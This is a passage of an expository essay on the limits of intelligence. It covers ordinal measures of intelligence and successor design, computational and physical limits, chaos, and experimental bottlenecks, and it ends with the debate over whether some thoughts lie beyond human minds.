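| Prints the program for 0 | 1 |
| Prints the program for 1 | 2 |
| Prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever | ω |
| Prints the program for ω | ω + 1 |

To reach ω, one has to notice the pattern in the previous steps and write a program that captures all of it, because repeating the same step is not enough. The same is true of ω × 2, ω² and many larger ordinals. Alexander conjectures that reaching each of these ordinals requires more intelligence than reaching the ones before it.

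His agents know only true statements and know everything that follows from them, and a computer could list what they know. He compares such an agent to an intelligent system abandoned in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a program. There is no highest level, because adding 1 to any ordinal gives a larger one. Each agent still has a definite level, because no program can list exactly the programs that stand for ordinals.

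### Designing a more intelligent successor

A sequence of ordinals can increase forever, but a decreasing sequence must end after finitely many steps. A sequence starting at 100 can take at most 100 steps down. If it starts at ω, the first step down must land on a whole number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps.

Alexander uses this to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. Suppose machine A designs machine B, knows B's code, and knows that everything B believes is true. A can then write a program that prints every program B will ever recognise as standing for an ordinal. Because A knows that B is right about all these programs, A knows that its own program also stands for an ordinal, one larger than any that B recognises. A is therefore more intelligent than B.

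If B designs C with the same understanding, and C designs D, each machine has a lower level than its designer, so the chain has to end. Alexander stresses that people who reject his measure still have to accept part of this. A theorem about his idealised agents rules out any infinite chain in which each agent knows the code of the next and knows that the next believes only truths. Reinhardt had earlier proved that no agent of this kind can know its own code and also know that it believes only truths.

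But people often build things they don't fully understand. Alexander's theorem requires a designer to know both the machine's code and that everything the machine concludes is true, whereas the developers of a neural network can inspect every number in it without knowing whether its conclusions are all true. He argues that a designer would at least want its successor to avoid false mathematical beliefs, but a designer can want this without knowing that it has succeeded. He also allows for one exception, in which two machines each write half of a third and keep their code secret from each other. Neither then knows the whole design, so the third machine might be more intelligent than both.

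His agents also have unlimited time, which removes most of the advantage of a better machine. The programmers of a chess engine may understand every line of its code and still lose to it, but with enough time they could carry out its calculations themselves. Alexander's result is compatible with a long series of machines, each of which finds in a minute what its designer would need a century to find. Many people would call that an intelligence explosion, although Hutter distinguishes greater speed from greater intelligence.

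### Are real numbers enough?

Alexander has another reason for using ordinals. He imagines a master agent that designs an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. He sees no reason this should be impossible. If intelligence were a real number and a significant improvement meant at least one more point, the series would eventually overtake the master, whatever the master's score. With ordinals, the designed agents can have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master can have level ω, which is greater than all of them.

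*Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a version of the Legg-Hutter measure that gives certain agents all an intelligence of 0, even though some of them in a certain sense outperform others. In a non-Archimedean number system, some quantities are so much larger than others that no finite number of copies of the smaller one adds up to the larger.

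Alexander also claims that real-valued rewards cannot express every goal. Suppose an agent's goal is to save a life and collect coins, but never to risk the life for any number of coins. If saving the life earns 1,000 and each coin earns 0.001, then 1,000,001 coins are worth more than the life. If successive coins instead earn 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their total stays below 1. But the agent would still accept a 1 in 10,000 risk to the life for the first coin, because it would lose 0.1 on average and gain 0.5. A larger reward for the life would reduce the risk the agent accepts but not eliminate it.

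This restricts Legg and Hutter's framework, in which every goal is a stream of real-valued rewards, but it is less clear how much the restriction matters. People who say that life is worth more than any amount of convenience still risk death by driving to the shops, so their own goals may not have this structure.

### How near the top humans are

Hutter leaves open whether humans are far below any upper limit on intelligence or fairly close to it. If we are far below it, people might experience something like an intelligence explosion despite the limit. If we are close, machines with enormous computing power but no better access to information than ours would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible.

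In favour of the second possibility, Hutter observes that behaviour that seemed irrational often turns out rational when someone identifies the right goal. "Maybe we are already near-optimal goal achievers," he writes, though he doubts it. The argument is weak because almost any behaviour looks optimal if one can choose the goal afterwards.

Hutter bases his doubt on a comparison of species. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and neither difference is only one of speed. He knows of no good argument that the series should end near us, even among biological minds. But these three species don't show how far the series continues. Chess provides better evidence, because programs now play better than the best humans, though this covers only one game. There is no comparable evidence for universal intelligence, because nobody has calculated a human's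 score or AIXI's.

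## Limits set by computation, physics and the world

Logic, physics and missing evidence limit every possible mind, however intelligence is measured. Some of these limits are so far above the human level that they hardly matter in practice, but others already stop people and would stop a much better mind at nearly the same place.

### Questions that no program can settle

Some problems have no general solution, however fast the computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually finish running. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H to predict whether D itself will finish, then does the opposite. If H predicts that D will finish, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

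Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. In the 2026 essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye infers that one superintelligence could in general predict another only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running it. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program, and a particular program may have a shortcut. For example, if a program counts to a trillion and then prints "done", anyone can predict its output without running it.

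Very small programs give some idea of where this limit is. There are about 17 trillion Turing machines with two symbols and five internal states. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals finished working out which of them stop when started on a blank tape. The slowest one to stop takes 47,176,870 steps. Nobody has done the same for six states, and deciding whether one of the unsolved machines stops is a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Mathematicians have also designed a machine with 745 states whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle, if those axioms are consistent. A mind that relied on the same axioms would therefore have to stop somewhere before 745 states, but nobody knows how far beyond five a better mind could get.

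### Problems that grow too fast

Other problems can be solved, but solving them takes too long. Suppose looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by 35, roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position.

| Speed-up | Extra steps in the same time |
|---|---|
| 35 times | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 |
| 1 million times | 3.9 |
| 1 trillion times | 7.8 |

A computer a million times as fast can therefore search fewer than four steps further ahead. For many practical problems, including scheduling and route planning, every known method that always finds the best answer takes exponential time in the worst case. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists, though they have no proof. If they are right, this limit applies to every possible reasoner, as Raye points out.

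However, the worst case may be rare. A delivery driver with 20 stops has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. They did this by exploiting the structure of the problem instead of listing every tour. A better method can also help more than a faster computer. In a game, the standard way of skipping irrelevant branches at best reduces the number of positions to examine to about its square root. A program that could look 8 moves ahead can then look 16 ahead, which would otherwise require a computer about 2 trillion times as fast. Even a small gain in depth can greatly improve results, because a player who sees a few moves further than an opponent may win nearly every game.

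### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour, which some program eventually produces, from feasible behaviour, which a program on a particular machine produces in the time available. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

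Russell and Subramanian propose a standard that a real machine can meet. Let V(l, M, E) be the average result when machine M runs program l in a set of environments E, weighted by how likely each environment is. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program gives the highest V of all the programs M can run. At least one program must qualify, because a finite machine can hold only finitely many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. One or more of these would get the best expected results at tournament chess, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify which.

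They prove results for simpler cases, such as a mail sorter that must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. In one example, the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine has three procedures that differ in quality and running time. The table also shows what each procedure would achieve alone, on this machine and on one twice as fast.

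| Quality | Running time | Expected result | On a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The middle procedure is best on the first machine, and running all three in turn does no better. On the faster machine, the slowest procedure is best. The faster machine raises the ceiling from 0.25 to 0.455, but no machine can exceed 0.7 with these procedures.

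This is compatible with Legg's proof that for every prediction program there is a better one. The better program is longer, so a machine with fixed memory eventually has no room for the next improvement. Every finite machine, including a brain, therefore has a ceiling. The definition gives no method for finding the best program, and there are far too many candidates to test, so nobody knows how far today's programs are below the ceilings of their computers.

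### Energy

Better hardware lets a mind compute more, but physics limits how good hardware can get. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), a modern chip uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch one element, roughly 3,500 times Landauer's minimum.

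A brain that runs on 12 watts could erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second, but estimates of how close it comes differ enormously. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, which is about 17 million times Landauer's minimum. These measurements cover only one sense in one insect. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the human brain at 79% of the maximum possible efficiency, because it uses about 3 watts for computing and communication and Landauer's minimum for that work would be 2.37 watts. The 2.37 watts comes from a model of how much information neurons erase, and a different model could change it by orders of magnitude. Sandberg, in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), similarly warns that anyone who calculates energy from an assumed number of operations per second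 for the brain can get any answer they want.

Even if the brain is close to the minimum, a machine can use more than 12 watts. And Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, which in principle have no minimum energy requirement. In practice, a computer has to erase its errors, which gives off heat.

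*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that on present chips a superintelligence would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Its example is Frontier, a supercomputer that performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) a second on 21 megawatts. If 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, Frontier's technology could do it on about 12.5 kilowatts. That is a thousand times what a brain uses, but a one-gigawatt power station could run 80,000 such machines. The argument therefore holds only if a superintelligence requires vastly more computation than a brain, which is possible, but the energy figures do not establish it.

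### Maximum speed

Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum mechanics and concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that critics thought Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. Lloyd bases his own limit on a later theorem, which states that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. This allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy, four times Bremermann's figure.

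This computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun gives off. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

Estimates for the brain are much lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One counts the signals that pass between neurons and assigns a number of operations to each. Another starts with the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second are more likely than not enough to match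 the brain's performance, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still relies on that estimate, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶.

| | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku, a supercomputer, in 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| A kilogram of ordinary matter, at Lloyd's limit | 10⁴⁰ |
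| A kilogram converted entirely into energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The last two rows count simple logical operations, of which one floating-point operation takes many, but this hardly matters for gaps of this size.

The speed of light also limits minds, because their parts have to communicate. Light crosses Lloyd's ten-centimetre computer in a third of a nanosecond, but each of its bits could change about ten billion times in that time, so its parts would have to work largely independently. Nerve signals are much slower. The fastest travel at about 120 metres a second and would take just over a millisecond to cross a brain. Light travels about 375 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

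### Why speed is not intelligence

The physical limits on speed are at least 10²³ times above Carlsmith's range for the brain, but a mind that much faster than a person would not necessarily be 10²³ times as intelligent. If each further step multiplies the work by 35, a machine 10²⁵ times as fast as a brain could search only about 16 steps further by blind search. Operations are also hard to count in a system that nobody understands. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics chip with 20 billion transistors that tick a billion times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times the chip's real capacity. The supercomputer Fugaku exceeded the whole of Carlsmith's range in 2020 but did not match a person, because no one had the software.

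Hutter separates speed from intelligence by asking what is sped up. If an agent and its world both run twice as fast, nothing changes for the agent. People in a simulated world could not notice that the computer running it had become faster unless they could see outside, where everything would seem to slow down. If only the world speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action but has less time to think about it. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, so its decisions should improve. But it also waits longer, by its own clock, for each new piece of information, and there may be a limit to how much it can do with the information it has.

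Hutter concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. Many programs give better answers when they have more time, so extra speed makes their decisions more intelligent. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it is less clear that the faster one is more intelligent. The distinction nearly disappears for tasks with a deadline, as in the mail sorter example. It matters most when a mind has to wait for something to happen in the outside world.

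### Missing evidence

Some questions can't be answered from the available data. Suppose people who take a vitamin are healthier than people who don't. The vitamin may improve their health, or healthy people may be more inclined to take vitamins. Both explanations can predict the same records, so more records of the same kind won't help. An experimenter who decides by coin toss who gets the vitamin can tell the two explanations apart. Raye concludes more generally that a superintelligence in a sealed room with all of humanity's data would eventually have to leave the room and intervene in the world.

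Other evidence has disappeared. No mind can recover a conversation from 1,000 years ago if every physical trace of it has dispersed. People run into this limit all the time, so it is close to the human level, but they can mistake evidence they cannot read for evidence that is gone. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal that crumble when unrolled. In 2025 researchers read the title of one, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus, which required both new X-ray scans and better analysis using machine learning.

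### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, an initial error of e becomes e × 2ᵗ after t days. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy then extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first thousandfold improvement added ten days, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on, the total gain would never exceed 20 days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

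AI models have moved forecasts somewhat closer to that limit. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from about four decades of weather records and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In results published in December 2024, it beat the European weather centre's leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures. The European centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20%. If errors doubled daily, a forecast with 20% less error would stay as accurate for about eight hours longer.

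Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got a more surprising result in 2025 with GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. They adjusted its estimate of the starting weather until its forecasts fitted what had happened later. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. This suggests that the two-week limit may be too pessimistic, but nobody could make such a forecast in advance, since the adjustments used the later weather. The adjustments also helped a different model much less, so some of them were compensating for flaws in GraphCast. AI models may also understate how fast tiny errors grow, which would make the weather look more predictable than it is.

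Chaos restricts some predictions much more than others. Li (2026) points out in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that physicists can predict how a gas will expand without tracking its particles. An agent that can act also does not need to predict as far ahead as one that can only watch. If errors in steering a ship double every hour, a pilot who corrects the course every ten minutes does not need to predict where an uncorrected ship would be next week.

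### Thinking and experiments

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that progress is slow only because there is too little intelligence "thinkism". He argues that nobody will find out how cells age just by thinking, because researchers have to do experiments, and cells and patients change at their own pace. François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that most human ability resides in civilisation, including its tools, books and institutions, and little in any single brain. He observed that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely have an exceptional effect on the world. He also argued that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously, because each discovery makes the next harder and removing one bottleneck exposes another.

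Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials and approvals. Infinitely fast thinkers would still need eight years. The same arithmetic applies to an old argument for a technological singularity, which Hutter quotes from Yudkowsky. If computer speed doubles every two years, and the computers take over the research, the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. But suppose half a year of each doubling is spent building factories, and faster computers don't shorten that time. Ten doublings then take about eight years, and infinitely many can't fit into any finite time.

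The usual reply is that a better mind needs fewer experiments. If a disease has 1,024 equally likely causes, a researcher who tests them one at a time needs about 512 experiments on average. One who can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining causes needs ten. No mind can average fewer than ten if each experiment has two possible outcomes. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how wasteful present research is. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, so a successful drug takes about ten attempts. A mind that could choose candidates with a 50% chance of success would need about two, even if each trial took as long as before.

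Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports each side. In mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory, ChatGPT has already helped solve an old problem. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on the ARC-AGI-3 games are direct evidence that a machine can learn from fewer experiments than people need, although the games, unlike cells, respond instantly and have no random noise.

Medicine is a harder test. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug for it. The company says it had a candidate in about 18 months. Results from a trial in patients appeared about four years later, in 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger and longer trials are needed. A single drug also cannot show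 whether candidates chosen by AI fail less often than others, and that failure rate matters more to the dispute than how quickly the software found this one.

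## Whether some thoughts are beyond human minds

A mind could be faster than people, finding in a minute a proof that takes a mathematician a year. It could be better at things people already do, such as choosing chess moves that grandmasters miss but can follow once someone explains them. Or it could grasp something that no human ever could, even with unlimited time and the best possible explanation. Machines are already faster than people at arithmetic and better at chess. Whether any mind could have thoughts that humans can't is disputed.

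### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks no such thoughts exist. The discussion thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The argument associated with Deutsch can be laid out like this:

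1. A human with enough time and external memory can carry out any computation.
2. Understanding is a kind of computation.
3. So a human can understand anything that any mind can understand.

Premise 1 is well founded. A Turing machine reads a symbol, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one square along. Turing modelled it on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so anyone who can follow such rules can run any program, given enough paper.

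Deutsch supports premise 2 by claiming that physics allows a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object as closely as anyone likes. In an essay quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. A brain is a physical object, so a computer could imitate one as it understands something. Some philosophers deny that the imitation would really understand anything, but the argument has a problem even if it would.

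### Running a program without understanding it

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding what it is about. The philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. A commenter on Deutsch's argument gives the example of a kindergartner who learns to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child could then perform any step that a computer performs, but would not know what the steps were for and could not work them out again after forgetting them.

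Many critics of Searle replied that his story is convincing only because people picture a crude rule book, such as a giant table of answers. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that a table covering every possible conversation would not fit in the observable universe. A program compact enough to run would need something like concepts and an ability to reason. This is a good reply to Searle, but it doesn't defend the universality argument, because the concepts would be in the program and not in the person following the rules.

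Deutsch would count a person and the paper they write on as one thinker. He quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and says that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he also considered attaching the equipment to the brain. A device that worked out and sent the signals that a missing part of the brain would have sent would do the same job as that part. He concludes that humans and artificial general intelligences have the same range.

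A person with such a device might well understand things that nobody understands now. But this changes the claim from what humans can understand to what they could become. If any addition is allowed, a chimpanzee with enough extra circuitry could understand quantum theory too, and Rees's comparison would no longer show a limit for chimpanzees or for us. Deutsch needs a reason to think that people require only more speed and memory, while chimpanzees require something else.

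### When "enough time" never comes

Premise 1 also allows unlimited time. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to work through one second of its activity. Deutsch can reasonably answer that we would use a computer, which could do it in a second or less.

Computers don't help as much when the work grows exponentially. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second on a problem of size n = 100. A method that takes n² steps finishes in ten microseconds, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years. Aaronson argues that a gap this large is in effect a difference in kind. He compares it to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

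Aaronson thinks that our ordinary idea of knowledge already depends on this gap. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43112609 − 1. Someone could try to beat the record by naming "the first prime larger than that". The phrase describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually print it, but no mathematician would say that the number was known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed. There is a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime, but nobody has a comparably fast one that is sure to find the next prime. More generally, he suggests that knowing a subject means having a method for answering a large range of questions about it in a reasonable amount of time.

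If understanding is like this, being able to reach an answer after 40 trillion years doesn't count as understanding, even slow understanding. A much shorter delay can also be too long. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that people may have to solve some problems to preserve the conditions in which they can solve any, so if they don't solve a problem in time, they may never solve it.

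However, exponential searches are infeasible for other minds too, so those minds would need a shortcut to solve such problems when we can't. If they can explain the shortcut, people can use it too, and those minds were only better than us at finding it. So the dispute is about whether there are shortcuts that nobody could explain to a human.

### The case for closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that thing. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with a species that can grasp everything. According to The Transmitter, he argued that the human brain can never understand human consciousness, even in principle, because our perceptual capacity limits the concepts we can form.

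McGinn's general point is more convincing than his example. Physicists have formed concepts, such as curved space, that are far from anything people perceive, so the limits of perception don't obviously prevent us from understanding consciousness.

In *A sliver of reality*, David Wolpert (2022), who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its food can is made from processed rocks, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines made of the same material. The dog sees the can and the lines but lacks the ideas that connect them, and presumably has no sense that anything is missing. We could be in the same position, so our never noticing an inconceivable thought is no evidence that there aren't any.

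Deutsch replies that believing in a realm only superhumans could explain is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". If we accept such a realm, he says, we might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone to explain the seasons. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses a hidden realm to explain something, since they could put whatever they liked in it. But the dog will never understand the metal and aircraft around it, and these are not supernatural. Likewise, the world could follow exact laws that some minds understand and we do not.

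### Do symbols make humans an exception?

Dogs and chimpanzees lack a general system of symbols, which may be the difference Deutsch needs between them and us. People can combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences, and can name and reason about things they cannot picture, such as a space with ten dimensions. Deutsch thinks that humans gained in a single jump a general ability to explain things, rather than reaching one level in a series that might continue above us. He presents this partly as a guess, and admits that we have little explanation of the abilities involved.

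An unlimited number of sentences could still leave something out, just as the even numbers go on forever without including any odd ones. Wolpert (2022) emphasises how limited human language is and asks whether mathematics inherits its limits. Everything in our mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols. Wolpert asks whether it is a lucky coincidence that reality can be described this way, or whether we cannot conceive of the parts of reality that such strings can't describe. He offers only a partial answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could give a full one.

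For many of the minds in this debate, though, finite strings are enough. If an alien or artificial mind is a program, then the program and any message it sends are finite strings, which people could write down. People can therefore use symbols to record any thought that such a mind can express, which no dog can do. But a reader may not understand the record, just as the child who copies out Boolean formulas doesn't understand them.

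### What a bigger brain might add

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who designed the Wolfram Language, speculates in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) about what minds would gain from having many more neurons than ours. He starts from *computational irreducibility*, which means that for many systems the only general way to find out what will happen is to run the rules step by step.

A light that switches on and off every second is reducible, because its state after a trillion seconds depends only on whether a trillion is even. Another process starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and a fixed rule colours each new row from the one before. A cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black, but not both. The colours in the middle column look random, and nobody has found a way to work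 out the trillionth one without computing an enormous number of the earlier steps.

Wolfram argues that even irreducible systems contain "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let a mind predict an outcome without working through every step. He thinks concepts correspond to these pockets. The word "rock", for example, lets us ignore the details of many images and still predict that kicking one will hurt. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, while artificial neural networks can already have millions of internal clusters that act somewhat like concepts, and most of these clusters have no name.

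On this view, a bigger brain could use more of these pockets at once. Wolfram suggests several effects:

- It could have far more words, so that one word did the work of a phrase. Speech would be quicker, but it would take longer to learn and be worse at expressing shades of meaning.
- It could have more working memory. Adults can hold about five to seven items in mind at once, which limits how deeply we can nest one phrase inside another.
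- It could control more moving parts. People can fly helicopters, but could not manage quadcopters until digital controllers did most of the work.
- It could know enough about distant fields to notice analogies between them that no single person is in a position to see.

Some of Wolfram's views support closure, the idea that some thoughts are beyond human minds. He compares a person listening to a bigger brain to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only the occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects that the bigger brain could give us a rough, simplified account. In his experience, most higher abstractions also involve familiar kinds of reasoning once one understands them. He suspects that there are some things even bigger brains could not understand, such as combinators, a notation from the 1920s that expresses even addition through abstract operations and that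 most people find almost impenetrable.

These are guesses, based on neural networks, animals and Wolfram's decades of designing a programming language. The number of neurons can't be all that matters, since an African elephant has about three times as many as a person but no comparable language. Most of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum. Wolfram thinks the size of a brain relative to its body is a better guide.

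### A proof that nobody can take in

Suppose a machine proves an important theorem in ten million lines, each of which follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. If checking a line takes a minute, a thousand people could check the proof in about four working weeks. They would then know that the theorem was true. But each would have seen only 10,000 lines, and none could say why the theorem was true.

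In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to produce a proof too long for any person to check. It shows that nobody can divide the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups without putting three numbers with a² + b² = c² in the same group. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and another program had to check it.

People may be able to understand a theorem even if a machine's proof of it is very long. Aaronson's example is the problem of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with no more than one in each. A program that tried every arrangement would have to rule out 10³⁰⁰³ of them, and large classes of cleverer algorithms also take exponential time. A person sees at once that 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon each can hold at most 1,000 pigeons. A theorem with a ten-million-line machine proof might also be true for a reason this simple.

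A theorem may also be true for no simple reason, since some theorems have only enormously long proofs. If a program could compute a limit on the length of any theorem's shortest proof, it could search every proof up to that length and settle whether a given statement was provable. Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no program can settle this for every statement.

Whether people can understand the proof depends on whether it can be summarised. If they can replace every ten lines with one statement, every ten of those statements with another, and so on, seven rounds reduce ten million lines to a single statement, and they can expand any part of it again. Mathematicians do something similar when they divide a long proof into lemmas. If no part of the proof can be summarised, Deutsch could say that it contains nothing to understand, and that a faster mind would only get through the lines sooner.

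The hard case in between is a proof that reduces to, say, 50 ideas, each of which makes sense only in relation to all the others. That gives 1,225 pairs to keep in view, compared with 21 for seven ideas. A mind with enough working memory could see the whole argument at once. A person with a good diagram could check every pair and answer any question about the proof, but might need a week for each answer. By Aaronson's standard, whether that person understands the proof depends on whether a week is a reasonable time. If understanding instead requires having all 50 ideas in mind together, no human could understand the proof without an enlarged memory. No one has found a theorem known to be like this, and it would be difficult to recognise one, because a mathematician might find a way to split the 50 ideas into groups of seven.
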